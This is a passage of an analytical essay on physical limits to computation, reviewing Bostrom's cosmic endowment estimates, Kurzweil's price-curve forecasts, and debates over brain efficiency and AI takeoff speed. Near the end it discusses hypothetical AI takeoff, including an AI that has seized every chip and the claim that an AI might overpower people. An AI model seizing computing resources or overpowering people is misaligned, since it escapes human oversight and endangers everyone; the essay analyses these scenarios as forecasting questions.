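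Bostrom's third condition is that a simulated brain has experiences. He assumed this in the paper on simulations, though he acknowledged that it is "not entirely uncontroversial". He needed only a weak version, that copying the brain's computations in enough detail, for example synapse by synapse, produces consciousness. If even that is false, the number of digital lives is zero no matter how fast computers are.

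Simulating a person might also take much more computing than Bostrom assumed. At 10^25 operations per second for each person, the top of the range from the workshop poll on brain emulation, his computers could support 10^30 people instead of 10^38. If they were also limited to the students' hardware, the number would fall to 10^24, close to his biological estimate.

The word "conservative" therefore describes the conclusion better than the figure of 10^42. If all three conditions hold, the number of possible lives remains enormous after cuts of many orders of magnitude, but 10^42 itself has no such margin. Caution about efficiency also does not protect against the failure of a whole condition. If nobody can settle other stars, for example, the supercluster total is irrelevant however carefully Bostrom estimated each star's computing power.

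### From 10^38 to 10^58

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the count to everything a civilization from Earth could ever reach, which he called the cosmic endowment. His calculation, which appears in a box in the book and is reproduced online in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, begins with self-copying probes. They could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at half the speed of light, or about 2 × 10^20 at 99%, before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range.

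Bostrom first counted biological people. He supposed that a tenth of the stars have a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with lives of a century:

2 × 10^19 planets × 10^9 people × 10^7 centuries = 2 × 10^35 lives.

He rounded this to 10^35. If people lived in rotating space habitats instead of on planets, he estimated, the total might reach 10^43.

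For digital people he again said that designs outlined in the literature give a lower bound, but nearly every input had changed since 2003.

| Input | "Astronomical Waste", 2003 | *Superintelligence*, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^20 |
| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^47 |
| Period counted | a century, 3 × 10^9 seconds | 10^18 seconds |
| Operations per life | 3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
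| Lives | 10^38 per century | 10^58 in total |

Multiplying the first three inputs for 2014 gives 10^85 operations. Dividing that by the last input, 10^27 operations per life, gives 10^58 lives. The last input assumes that an emulation needs 10^18 operations per second for a hundred subjective years.

Seven of the twenty added orders of magnitude come from including more stars. About eight come from counting lives until the stars burn out instead of over one century, after allowing for the slightly greater amount of computation assumed per life. The other five come from assuming more efficient computers.

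The change in efficiency weakens the claim that the total is a lower bound. Bostrom assumed molecular-scale mechanical computers, like Drexler's, and said they could come close to Landauer's limit. But 10^47 is the limit itself for an irreversible computer running at 300 kelvin on the Sun's output, so the box uses a maximum as an input to a lower bound. Bradbury's 10^42 was lower because Drexler's design uses far more than the minimum energy for each instruction.

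One defence is that a single mechanical switch might get close to the limit even though a complete instruction does not. In that case 10^47 counts bit erasures, while the 10^18 operations per second for a brain are floating-point operations. At roughly 15,000 switches per floating-point operation, the total falls to about 7 × 10^53 lives. Replacing 10^47 with Bradbury's 10^42 gives 10^53. These corrections are alternatives and should not be combined.

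The new assumption is also close to the one Bostrom had rejected. Ćirković's estimate works out at 1.6 × 10^48 bits per second for a star as bright as the Sun. The 2014 figure is about one order of magnitude lower, while the 2003 figure was six orders lower.

Doubts about the number of usable stars are smaller and barely affect a total with 58 zeros. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach only about one-thirtieth as many stars as probes travelling at 99% of it. According to *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, probes can never reach matter beyond about 5 billion parsecs, or 16 billion light-years. The average distance to a point in a sphere of that size is three quarters of its radius, so an average trip would take even light more than 12 billion years. A star like the Sun shines for only about 10 billion years, so many of today's bright stars will have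 burned out before a probe arrives, although smaller stars last much longer.

Bostrom thought the true number was probably larger. He mentioned reversible computing, computing at lower temperatures and other sources of energy such as dark matter. A commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment* compared his 10^85 operations with an upper limit of 1.35 × 10^120, which the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman derived from the accelerating expansion of the universe. That limit is about 35 orders of magnitude above Bostrom's total.

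### Early doubts

One early reader of "Astronomical Waste" suspected that 10^38 was too high. The reader could not easily find Bradbury's manuscript online, and expected what is feasible in practice to fall far short of what is possible in theory. Working from the bottom up, the reader estimated that Earth had perhaps 10 billion computers, each performing about 10^10 floating-point operations per second, for a total of 10^20. Allowing for more and faster machines, the reader guessed that Earth might eventually reach 10^25 to 10^30.

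At Bostrom's 10^17 operations per second per brain, that is enough for between 100 million and 10 trillion digital people. The lower figure is smaller than Earth's present population, so on that estimate digital people might never outnumber biological ones.

The reader's guess is at least twelve orders of magnitude below 10^42. Most of the difference comes from the supply of energy, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If Drexler's computers used all of the light that reaches the Earth, they would perform about 2 × 10^33 operations per second, three orders of magnitude above the top of the reader's range. The estimates also differ because the reader was guessing what people on Earth would probably build, while Bostrom was calculating what a civilization could do with whole stars.

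The reader's doubts about travel were more damaging to the 2003 figure. The Voyager spacecraft move roughly ten thousand times slower than light. At that speed a probe would need 10^12 years to cross the supercluster, and every star like the Sun would burn out long before it finished. Bostrom's estimate therefore depends on spacecraft thousands of times faster than any that existed when he made it. The reader still concluded that the expected number of future minds was very large, since even a small chance of a huge total adds a lot to the expected number.

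Some later readers objected to counting lives at all. One commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment* pointed out that Bostrom's numbers assume separate, human-like individuals. Digital minds might be immortal, copy themselves freely, or form swarms in which individuals are not the main thing of value. The commenter accepted that the future could be huge but thought an exact exponent made a poorly understood subject look quantitative. Another noted that if expanding alien civilizations are common, humanity might get far fewer stars than its probes could reach.

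### How reference pages restate the figures

Writers most easily omit the assumption about which computer is used. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, a 2017 reference page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, attributes 10^42 operations per second to "simply surrounding a star with solar panels". The panels supply only the energy, and with the supercomputer that the Leicester students chose, they would support about a millionth as many operations. Yudkowsky is open about how rough the other steps are, calling his figure for the brain "handwavy" and the final total "extreme handwaving".

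That total is at least 10^54 years of good-quality life. Yudkowsky assumed 4 × 10^20 stars, 10^25 people around each and a billion years of starlight, which gives 4 × 10^54 years, or 4 × 10^52 lives of a century. This is more than five orders of magnitude below Bostrom's 10^58, mostly because Yudkowsky kept the 10^42 figure from 2003. His page and the box in *Superintelligence* both present their totals as minimums, but neither mentions that the minimum depends on whether computers work at Drexler's efficiency or at Landauer's limit.

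Summaries of the later figure tend to be even shorter. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, puts the endowment at at least about 10^85 operations, equivalent to 10^58 emulated lives. It keeps the condition that humanity colonizes space, but leaves out the speed of the probes, the type of computer and Bostrom's assumption that the universe contains no other civilizations. A commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment* gave no conditions and insisted that 10^58 lives is "a conservative lower bound".

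Other writers have treated lower bounds as upper bounds. An article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) notes Bostrom's remark that an upper limit on computing power is hard to determine, then lists Drexler's sugar cube, Bradbury's 10^42 and Lloyd's laptop as attempts to determine one. Bostrom had offered the first two as lower bounds, and only Lloyd had calculated an upper bound. The article also says Bostrom believes that enormous computing power will be available, although in his paper he only asks readers to suppose that such predictions are correct.

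Orange Pill Wiki's *Cosmic Endowment* presents 10^58 as a number of bits rather than lives, and traces it to the physicist Max Tegmark and to physical limits on information and energy. It also presents the number as an upper bound, which would mean that physics forbids anything larger, whereas Bostrom had argued that the true number is probably higher.

Turning the potential number of lives into a forecast requires a probability for each condition. Newberry (2021) did this in *How many lives does the future hold?* and estimated an expected total of about 10^30 lives, or 10^28 on very pessimistic assumptions about settling space. An expected value is at least as large as any one outcome multiplied by its probability, so an expected total of 10^30 implies that the chance of reaching Bostrom's 10^58 is at most about 1 in 10^28.

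## Kurzweil's dates for reaching the limits, 2005

Unlike Bostrom, who calculated what a civilization could do but not when, Kurzweil (2005) gave dates in *The Singularity Is Near*. He thought that a kilogram of matter could perform 10^42 calculations per second while staying cold, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2080. Lloyd's ultimate laptop could reach about 5 × 10^50. Kurzweil predicted that engineers would end up between the two figures, and he expected that "we will get very close to the ultimate limits."

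Kurzweil acknowledged Lloyd's conditions. He told readers that converting a laptop's whole mass into energy is essentially a thermonuclear explosion, that correcting errors takes energy, and that he found it difficult to imagine technologies that would fully reach the limit. His forecast was therefore a considered one and should be tested on its reasoning. (He also misstated Lloyd's formula as π times the energy divided by Planck's constant. The factor should be 4, but he rounded the energy up, so the result still comes to about 5 × 10^50.)

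### A kilogram of rock

The figure of 10^42 comes from a thought experiment about an ordinary rock. Its atoms vibrate, share electrons and change their spins, and Kurzweil treats each change as a calculation:

10^27 bits × 10^15 changes per bit per second = 10^42 calculations per second.

Lloyd had estimated the same quantity for matter with its atoms intact and got 10^40, assuming 10^25 atomic nuclei with one bit each. Both authors use the same rate of change, so the factor of 100 between their results comes entirely from the number of bits per atom.

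Kurzweil based that number on an experiment at the University of Oklahoma. In *NMR molecular photography*, Khitrin, Ermakov and Fung described storing a picture of 32 × 32 dots, or 1,024 bits, in the spins of hydrogen nuclei in a liquid crystal, and reading it back from the crystal's magnetic signals. Each molecule has 19 hydrogen atoms, so Kurzweil counted at least 50 bits per atom and used 100 for the rock. He set aside Sandberg's much higher estimate, four million bits per hydrogen atom, because nobody had demonstrated it.

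The experiment does not support even 50 bits per atom. A hydrogen nucleus has two spin states, so 19 nuclei have 2^19 fully distinguishable states and can hold 19 bits. The experimenters recovered 1,024 bits because their instrument measures the combined signal of a vast number of molecules, all carrying the same picture. At one bit per atom, Kurzweil's figure for the rock drops to Lloyd's 10^40. The correction barely affects his forecast, because his price curve rises by a factor of 100 in about four years around 2080.

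### Whether the rock is computing

Kurzweil conceded that the activity in a rock is not "very meaningfully organized". The most useful calculation he could get from a rock was to drop it and time the fall. He counted this as one calculation per second, or 10^-42 of the rock's capacity. By the same measure, he estimated that the human brain achieves 10^-26 of its capacity.

Random motion can reasonably be counted when estimating a ceiling. If each step of a computation requires an atom to change state, a computer can't take more steps than its atoms take. An estimate for a design must also account for the parts that set the starting state, make each change depend on earlier ones as the program requires, and read the answer, all of which take up matter. Kurzweil reports that Sandberg's Zeus, which is mostly cables, would perform up to 10^61 calculations per second with 10^25 kilograms, or 10^36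 per kilogram, a millionth of the figure for the rock. Drexler's mechanical computer, which Kurzweil calls more conservative, would perform 10^24 calculations per second per litre.

The rock is also a poor guide to how much heat a computer would give off. Kurzweil pointed out that a rock needs no power and gives off no appreciable heat, and inferred that a well-organized kilogram of matter could compute with as little heat. But a rock stays cool because nobody corrects its errors. Kurzweil mentions an error rate of one in 10^10 operations as an example. At 10^42 operations per second, that makes 10^32 errors per second. Erasing one bit per error at room temperature would produce about 3 × 10^11 watts of heat, almost a tenth of the world's average electricity use, in an object the size of a laptop. To keep the heat below 100 watts, the computer could make no more than one error in about 3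 × 10^19 operations.

### The price curve

Kurzweil got his dates from a chart of 49 twentieth-century computing machines. Over those hundred years, the computing power that $1,000 could buy rose from 10^-5 to 10^8 calculations per second. It doubled every three years at the start of the century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end, so Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate was increasing.

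A short model in his appendix gives a reason. Suppose that computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows in proportion to computing power. Then W grows exponentially. Now suppose that the resources N that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, at a rate g. With a as a constant,

dW/dt = aNW, where N = N₀e^(gt),

and the solution is a double exponential:

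W = W₀ exp[(aN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

The dates he read off the extended curve imply faster and faster doubling.

| Period | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 10^-5 to 10^8 | 2.3 years |
| 2000–2023 | 10^8 to 10^16 | 10 months |
| 2023–2049 | 10^16 to 10^26 | 9 months |
| 2049–2080 | 10^26 to 10^42 | 7 months |
| 2080–2100 | 10^42 to 10^60 | 4 months |

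On this curve, $1,000 buys the equivalent of an ultimate laptop in about 2090, about 160 years earlier than the date in Lloyd's remark about Moore's law.

Kurzweil expected critics to object that exponential growth always runs into a limit, and he had a good answer. Each technology does level off, but as it does, money moves to its successor, which usually has a small market already. Around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors were already selling in portable radios. By his count the trend had passed through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Anyone who predicted the end of progress from the limits of one of the first four would have been wrong.

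Kurzweil's second argument is that machines vastly more intelligent than people will be doing the engineering by the time a kilogram can perform 10^42 calculations per second. He expected them to work out how to reach 10^43, then 10^44, and so on. On this view, it would be a mistake to judge the difficulty by what human engineers find difficult.

### Thirty-four more orders of magnitude

The chart covers 13 orders of magnitude, and 10^42 is 34 orders of magnitude beyond its end. When $1,000 buys 10^16, Kurzweil's estimate for one brain, 26 will remain. Five technologies produced the first 13 orders of magnitude, so at the same average gain per technology, the next 34 would take about 13 more technologies. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a run of successes, gives a 5/18, or 28%, chance of 13 more successful transitions between technologies after the first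 four. That chance is far from negligible, but the calculation doesn't account for the 2080 deadline or the approaching ceiling.

The physical limits are the larger problem. Every machine on the chart worked dozens of orders of magnitude below them, so the data can't show how growth behaves near them. The model can't show this either, because W in the formula rises past 10^50 and every other number without slowing. Kurzweil accepts that growth must stop somewhere, so the whole succession of technologies must level off, as each technology in it did, but the chart doesn't show how far below the limits this will begin.

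The argument from smarter engineers has the same gap. If greater intelligence always yielded another factor of ten, it would eventually yield 10^51 per kilogram, which exceeds the limit Kurzweil accepts. Intelligence must therefore stop helping at some point, and the argument gives no reason to place that point at 10^50 rather than 10^42 or 10^30. Kurzweil did suspect that limits would be overcome, and cited a 1920s analysis that had seemed to show jet aircraft were infeasible. But that analysis was based on engines as people then imagined them, so it was wrong about a design rather than a physical limit.

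The trend would also have to continue through several changes in the kind of computer being sold. If $1,000 buys about a litre of hardware, the curve passes Drexler's computer in the mid-2040s and climbs another 18 orders of magnitude by 2080. Factories would have to build computers with atomic precision and sell them at the price of a laptop. Nearly every operation would have to be reversible, as in Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter. Going beyond roughly 10^40 to 10^42 operations per second per kilogram would require matter whose atoms are no longer intact.

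### From the solar system to the universe

Soon after 2080, the price curve stops describing improvements in computers. Kurzweil projected that by 2100, $1,000 would buy 10^60 calculations per second. Even at Lloyd's limit, that speed requires nearly two million tonnes of matter. A trillion dollars would buy 10^69 calculations per second, which at the cold rate of 10^42 per kilogram requires 10^27 kilograms, about half the mass of Jupiter. Kurzweil estimated that the solar system outside the Sun contains about a sixth of that mass, excluding hydrogen and helium, though he considered the Sun "fair game" eventually.

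Kurzweil expected self-replicating machines to convert matter into computers, which would explain how prices could keep falling after density stopped rising. But the curve would then measure how fast machines can take planets apart, and the prices of twentieth-century computers are not evidence of that speed.

Kurzweil put the capacity of the universe at 10^90 calculations per second, a figure he repeats in the book's *Epilogue* (2005). He projected that civilization would reach this level well before the end of the twenty-second century if there is a way around the speed of light, and that it would otherwise take billions of years. He said he would bet that there is a way, but called this speculation.

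Kurzweil credits the figure of 10^90 to Lloyd and describes the method as dividing the energy of the universe by Planck's constant. That division gives about 10^102, and Lloyd's formula gives 7 × 10^102. Lloyd's 10^90 was the number of bits the universe's matter can store, so Kurzweil seems to have mistaken a storage capacity for a speed. This makes his figure 13 orders of magnitude too low, a gap his curve would cover in about 14 years at its 2090s pace.

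### A latest date for Moore's law

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Krauss and Starkman combined a growth trend with a limit on how much information a civilization could ever process in a universe whose expansion is accelerating.

Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilization sending out self-replicating machines that spread at almost the speed of light, convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Because space is expanding, galaxies beyond a distance called the horizon recede faster than light, and machines that travel more than halfway to the horizon can never get a signal back. The civilization can therefore collect energy from only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion also weakens the returning radiation to an eighth of its energy on average, so the civilization receives 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5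 × 10^67 joules.

The horizon also gives off faint radiation, which sets a lowest practical temperature of about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. Dividing the energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years for any civilization. That limit fits a doubling time of 18 months, since 10^120 is 399 doublings, which take 598 years. At two years per doubling, the limit would be about 800 years.

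Their ceiling may be too low, because a reversible computer need not dissipate kT ln 2 for every bit it processes. But this hardly changes the conclusion, since a limit a billion times higher would allow only 30 more doublings, or 45 years.

Kurzweil and the physicists Krauss and Starkman all extended an exponential trend until it met a physical limit. Krauss and Starkman treated that date as the latest at which growth can end, so they are right whether it ends in 2030 or in 2500. Kurzweil treated it as the date when computing would reach the limit, so he is wrong if growth slows at any point before then.

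### The forecasts that have come due

Kurzweil's earliest forecasts can now be checked. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He gave several dates for when $1,000 would buy the same speed: 2025 from the chart, 2023 in the appendix, and about 2020 with specialized chips and idle computers on the internet.

Prices have not fallen that fast. A post on the forum LessWrong, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, defends Kurzweil's curve by adding a graphics card from 2023, the AMD RX 7600, and finds that the trend has continued essentially unabated. The card cost $269 at launch and performs about 21.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 8 × 10^13 per second for $1,000. That is more than a hundred times below 10^16, a gap that is easy to miss on a chart spanning 19 orders of magnitude.

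Growth did continue, as the post says. Going from Kurzweil's 10^8 in 2000 to the card's 8 × 10^13 took one doubling every 14 months. His curve required one every ten months, and over 23 years that small difference accounts for the whole shortfall. Some of the growth came from switching from general-purpose processors to graphics chips. This supports his point about successor technologies, but buyers can make that switch only once. Among graphics chips alone, performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for general ones, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found in 2017 that the cheapest hardware was improving only tenfold every 10 to 16 years, after improving tenfold every four years for a quarter-century.

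The table extends each rate forward from the 2023 card. The later rows are not forecasts, because there is no reason to expect any of these rates to hold for centuries.

| Rate after 2023 | $1,000 buys 10^16 | 10^26 | 10^42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's dates | 2023 | 2049 | 2080 |
| Doubling every 14 months | 2031 | 2070 | 2132 |
| Doubling every 2.1 years (Epoch AI) | 2038 | 2107 | 2219 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Epoch AI) | 2040 | 2123 | 2256 |
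| Tenfold every 10 years (AI Impacts) | 2044 | 2144 | 2304 |

At Epoch AI's rates, $1,000 would buy about 2 × 10^14 32-bit operations per second in 2026. Counting 4-bit operations, which are less precise, gives a figure closer to 10^16. Nvidia's RTX 5070, launched in 2025 at $549, is rated at 988 trillion of these per second, or 1.8 × 10^15 for $1,000. That is still less than a fifth of 10^16, even with the kind of specialized hardware that was expected to bring the date forward to 2020.

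Kurzweil's later numbers also fall short of his curve. In a talk transcribed on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that computing per dollar had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, which is one doubling every 18 months over about 85 years. He put a recent Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. That is 5 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000, a twentieth of what his appendix had projected for 2023.

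The miss matters less for his forecasts about AI. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10^14 to 10^15, and chose 10^16 to be cautious. By 2023, $1,000 bought roughly 10^14. AI companies also train and run their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, so the most capable systems did not depend on the price of a computer as powerful as the brain falling to $1,000.

The famous date of 2045 depends more on price. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s (his appendix has 2049) and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new hardware would then perform 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times his estimate for all human brains. He called the resulting transformation the Singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he doesn't explain why profound change would come when computing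 exceeds human brains a billionfold, but not when it matches them in the early 2030s. It suggests that 2045 makes more sense as a date by which something disruptive should already have happened.

That date does not depend on the limits, because 10^26 for $1,000 is far below them. In a review on the website Fourmilab, the programmer John Walker noted that the Singularity requires only well-understood physics, and that the speculative physics comes up mainly in the discussion of ultimate limits. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the nearer dates. He still expects that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains to it.

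## The limits in arguments about superintelligence, 2008 to 2026

Kurzweil gave a date for getting close to the physical limits. Most later writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, have cited the limits without a timetable. They start from the distance between the limits and the human brain, and draw one or more of these conclusions:

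- Minds far more capable than ours are possible.
- Once AI matches people, it will improve quickly, or by a great deal.
- A superintelligence will operate near the limits.

If more computing can produce more intelligence, the physical limits support the first conclusion. The other two are forecasts, so they also need evidence about how human or artificial engineers would bring computers closer to those limits.

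### Room above the human brain

In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky argued that physics would allow a brain that thinks a million times faster than ours, even without reversible computing or lower temperatures. The 2011 online book chapter *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls human ability "not a natural plateau for intelligence" and attributes its level to accidents such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through the birth canal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times per second, with a 2014 processor, which ran at about two billion cycles per second, and noted that a computer can fill a warehouse.

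Such comparisons don't need Lloyd's or Bremermann's figures. If an existing machine already beats the brain in some respect, the brain can't be at the physical limit in that respect. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this way in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, and they put the fastest neurons at about a hundred impulses per second. Suppose that doing the work of one impulse took a thousand switches in a row:

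10^9 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

A digital mind could then think 10,000 times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer present transistors as a lower bound on one aspect of what is physically possible. They say they are not predicting how many switches a faithful simulation of a neuron would take.

The argument still needs a link between computing and intelligence. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, supplies part of it in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He argues that an agent can steer the world only if it can predict the results of its actions, and that learning to predict well takes a great deal of computing. This makes computing necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, since a fast computer running a bad program still produces bad answers.

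Arguments from speed and numbers require a weaker assumption: that some program can match a person, not that anyone knows how to design a better kind of mind. Hardware that ran such a program 10,000 times faster than a person thinks would let it do a year's thinking in under an hour, and more hardware would run more copies. The conclusion that minds far beyond ours are possible is therefore well supported, and it would hold even if the true limits were many orders of magnitude below Lloyd's.

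Yudkowsky and Soares go further by writing that "machines could get near those limits". The laws of physics alone can't show that anyone could find a way to build such machines. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when machines might get there or what fraction of the limits they might reach. Their case for danger doesn't depend on this claim, because they also write that a strong advantage in one or two respects may be enough for an AI to overpower people.

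### From a large gap to fast progress

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) linked the brain's distance from the limits of computation to the speed of an AI takeoff. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits of energy efficiency, he wrote, hardware should improve by about that much after AI matches the brain. He thought this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, and much less if AI speeds up the research. The result could be a "hard takeoff", a jump to superintelligence within days or weeks. But Cannell believes the brain is already near the practical limits, so he expects a slower takeoff.

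Six orders of magnitude is 20 doublings, so covering them in two decades requires one doubling a year. Ho and colleagues measured one doubling every 2.7 years for energy efficiency, and at that rate 20 doublings would take 54 years.

Bostrom lists the advantages that machines could ultimately have and treats how quickly they could gain them as a separate question. His answer depends on how much effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky likewise identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much smarter an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. If each improvement makes the next one much harder, growth can stop far below any physical limit. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept, in *But won't we run out of data*, that AI techniques might hit "some sort of wall"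 before superintelligence.

Approaching the limits would require new hardware as well as better AI. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI finds it plausible that automating AI research would make AI systems much better very quickly, but considers it unproven that a large supply of expert AIs could then build extreme technologies within a couple of years, because that assumes a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle. Computers like Drexler's would also require experiments, machine tools and factories, and greater intelligence might speed up some of this work much more than the rest.

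### How close the brain is to a limit

In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can carry another impulse. He concluded that an AI much more efficient than the brain is "in principle possible".

Cannell calculated in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. His estimate has three parts:

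- A switch that uses only the Landauer minimum fails about half the time. A reliable one needs up to one electronvolt, more than fifty times as much.
- A synapse does roughly the work of an 8-bit multiplication with analog signals, which needs about 100,000 charge carriers to be precise enough. At 10^14 to 10^15 such operations per second, the brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt.
- If every nanometre of wiring uses as much energy as a switch, sending signals through the brain takes up to another watt.

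Cannell estimated that the brain uses about 10 watts and claimed that this leaves little room for improvement. He limited the claim to conventional computers, which erase information as they work.

The apparent room for improvement depends heavily on the choice of limit. The table assumes a brain that weighs 1.4 kilograms, runs on 20 watts and performs 10^15 operations per second.

| Limit for a computer like the brain | Operations per second | Orders of magnitude above the brain |
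|---|---|---|
| Lloyd, all mass used as energy | 8 × 10^50 | 36 |
| Lloyd, atoms intact | 10^40 | 25 |
| Landauer's limit, one erasure per operation | 7 × 10^21 | 7 |
| Landauer's limit, 512 erasures per operation | 10^19 | 4 |
| Cannell, conventional hardware | about 10^16 | about 1 |

Cannell repeated his criticism in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), and a forum member called DaemonicSigil replied within weeks in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). DaemonicSigil objected that Cannell had described how brains and present chips work rather than what thermodynamics requires. Holding a bit reliably takes more than the minimum energy, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital 8-bit multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts in principle, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Moving a bit has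 no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

In the discussion, Cannell said he had always meant conventional computers and agreed that he should write "limits for conventional computation". The change matters because thermodynamics has held through every revolution in physics, whereas a new invention could disprove the claim that superconducting wires are impractical.

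A prize contest then drew more than a hundred comments on the technical details. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a calculation for a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. One watt of signal goes in, 0.094 watts come out, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second:

0.906 watts ÷ (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second × 10^5 millimetres) ≈ 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre.

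This is less than a hundredth of the 10^-14 joules that Cannell had presented as a theoretical minimum for wires. The physicist Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners, explained the error. Cannell had treated a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each losing energy as it copied a bit to the next. In a short wire on a chip, the voltage rises along the whole length at nearly the same moment, so no such copying takes place.

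The cable is far too thick to fit on a chip, so it doesn't show that chipmakers can match its efficiency. Wires on chips use about as much energy as Cannell calculated, for engineering reasons. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman in these fields, had given a talk on Cannell's views and ended up "much more skeptical" of them. He still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible and important.

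Two physicists had expressed similar doubts before the dispute began. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected the machinery that carries a single bit along a nerve fibre to be very far from the theoretical limits. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. Cannell's figure is best read as an estimate for one family of designs, which engineers may keep using for some time.

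### What a nearly optimal brain would imply

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, superintelligence remains possible. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that an AI could use a brain the size of a factory. A one-gigawatt power station could run the equivalent of 100 million brains at 10 watts each. Cannell himself estimated that efficient hardware and near-future power supplies would allow up to a trillion brain-scale agents.

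Heat doesn't rule out a large advantage in speed either. Cannell calculated that an artificial brain's power use rises in proportion to its speed, from 10 watts at the speed of a human brain to 10 megawatts at a million times that speed. A brain-sized object using 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. At the 10,000-fold speed in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the same rule gives 100 kilowatts, about as much as ten of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers use. The machine would have to be larger than a human body to stay cool, and the longer wires would slow it somewhat.

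Cannell also used evidence about engineering against his main target, the idea that an AI could become vastly more capable within days on the hardware that trained it. He estimated in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips in 2023, together capable of about 10^26 operations per day. He put the training of a human-level AI at 10^24 to 10^26 operations and assumed that each further step in capability would take ten times more. If training took 10^26 operations, an AI that had seized every chip would need about ten days for its first step. If it took 10^24, the AI might manage three steps in a week. Cannell noted that growth in the supply of chips would shift these estimates, so they applied only to 2023. They also assume that software improves only gradually, and he admitted that his evidence for this was weaker.

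He has separately argued against Jupiter brains because signals take too long to cross a planet. He thought a computer ten billion times smaller would probably be better. This is reasonable for a single train of thought, but Sandberg found that a larger machine can still do more in total. A computer with a ten-billionth of the Earth's volume would also be six kilometres across, so the argument still allows for machines much larger than brains or present data centres.

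### Looking for a usable limit

The absolute physical limits on computation are too remote to constrain any plan. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Dan Roberts, a physicist who works on AI, calculates that about 10^37 AI chips packed together, weighing as much as 80 million Suns, would collapse into a black hole. He uses the figure only to show people who imagine AI as an all-powerful god that "there's no such thing as unbounded computation", which is a valid use of a physical limit.

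Roberts also described economic limits that would apply much sooner. When he wrote, a computer for training a leading model cost about $100 million, and he thought that five further generations, each about ten times as expensive as the last, would exhaust the world's resources. At the price he assumed, a year of world economic output would buy fewer than two billion chips, whose combined computing power would be about 28 orders of magnitude less than the black hole's. He concluded that physical limits probably make no practical difference to anyone who thinks of AI as a technology.

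*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, tries to find more practical limits. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new method trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen tenfold.

| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude | How Forethought estimates it |
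|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | 2 with present methods, 6 in total | energy per operation, up to Landauer's limit |
| Chip production | 5 on Earth, 14 in total | energy supply, up to the Sun's whole output |

For software, Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations and assumes that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, takes 10^29, a gap of five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds four to ten more because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning method, then takes the middle of the resulting range.

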